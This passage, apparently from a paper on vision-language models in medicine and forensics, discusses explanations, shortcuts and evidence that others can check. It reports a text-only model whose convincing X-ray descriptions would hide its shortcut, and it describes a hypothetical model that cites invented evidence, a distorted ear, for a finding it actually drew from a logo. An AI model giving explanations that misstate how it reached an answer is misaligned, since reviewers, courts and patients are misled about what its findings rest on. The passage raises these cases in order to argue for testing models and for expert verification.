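Reading a model's explanations may not reveal that it relied on a shortcut. The text-only model that outscored radiologists also wrote convincing descriptions of X-rays, so its explanations would have hidden the shortcut just as well as its scores did. Testing a model on swapped images and unusual cases is a better way to detect such shortcuts. An explanation helps with an unfamiliar case only if someone can check its claims, and for rare anatomy that may require the expertise the user hoped the model would provide.

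### Evidence that other people can check

People need more than accuracy from a medical or forensic judgement. A surgeon has to know where the lesion is, and a second doctor may need to review the diagnosis. In court, the other side's expert should be able to examine the feature that supposedly shows a photograph is fake. Sieker and colleagues point out that European data protection law refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

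It is much harder to say which track record applies to a particular VLM answer than to a blood test. Doctors and courts already accept results without reasons, such as those of a blood test with a known error rate, and this could support trusting a VLM on its record alone. But a laboratory measures a blood test's error rate for one substance under controlled conditions, while a VLM may have to answer thousands of different questions about very different images.

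When a finding may be disputed, the evidence in a model's explanation has to be present in the image, but it doesn't have to be what produced the answer. For example, a model might detect a fake photograph from a logo in the corner but cite a distorted ear as evidence. If the ear really is distorted, experts can still debate what the distortion means. If the ear is normal, the other side can use the error to discredit the whole finding, even though the photograph is fake. A correct answer with invented evidence may then fare worse than the same answer with no explanation.

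The simplest safeguard is for a qualified person to confirm each observation before anyone acts on it. If a model cites an effusion and a radiologist finds it on the scan, the radiologist can report it on their own authority, whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.
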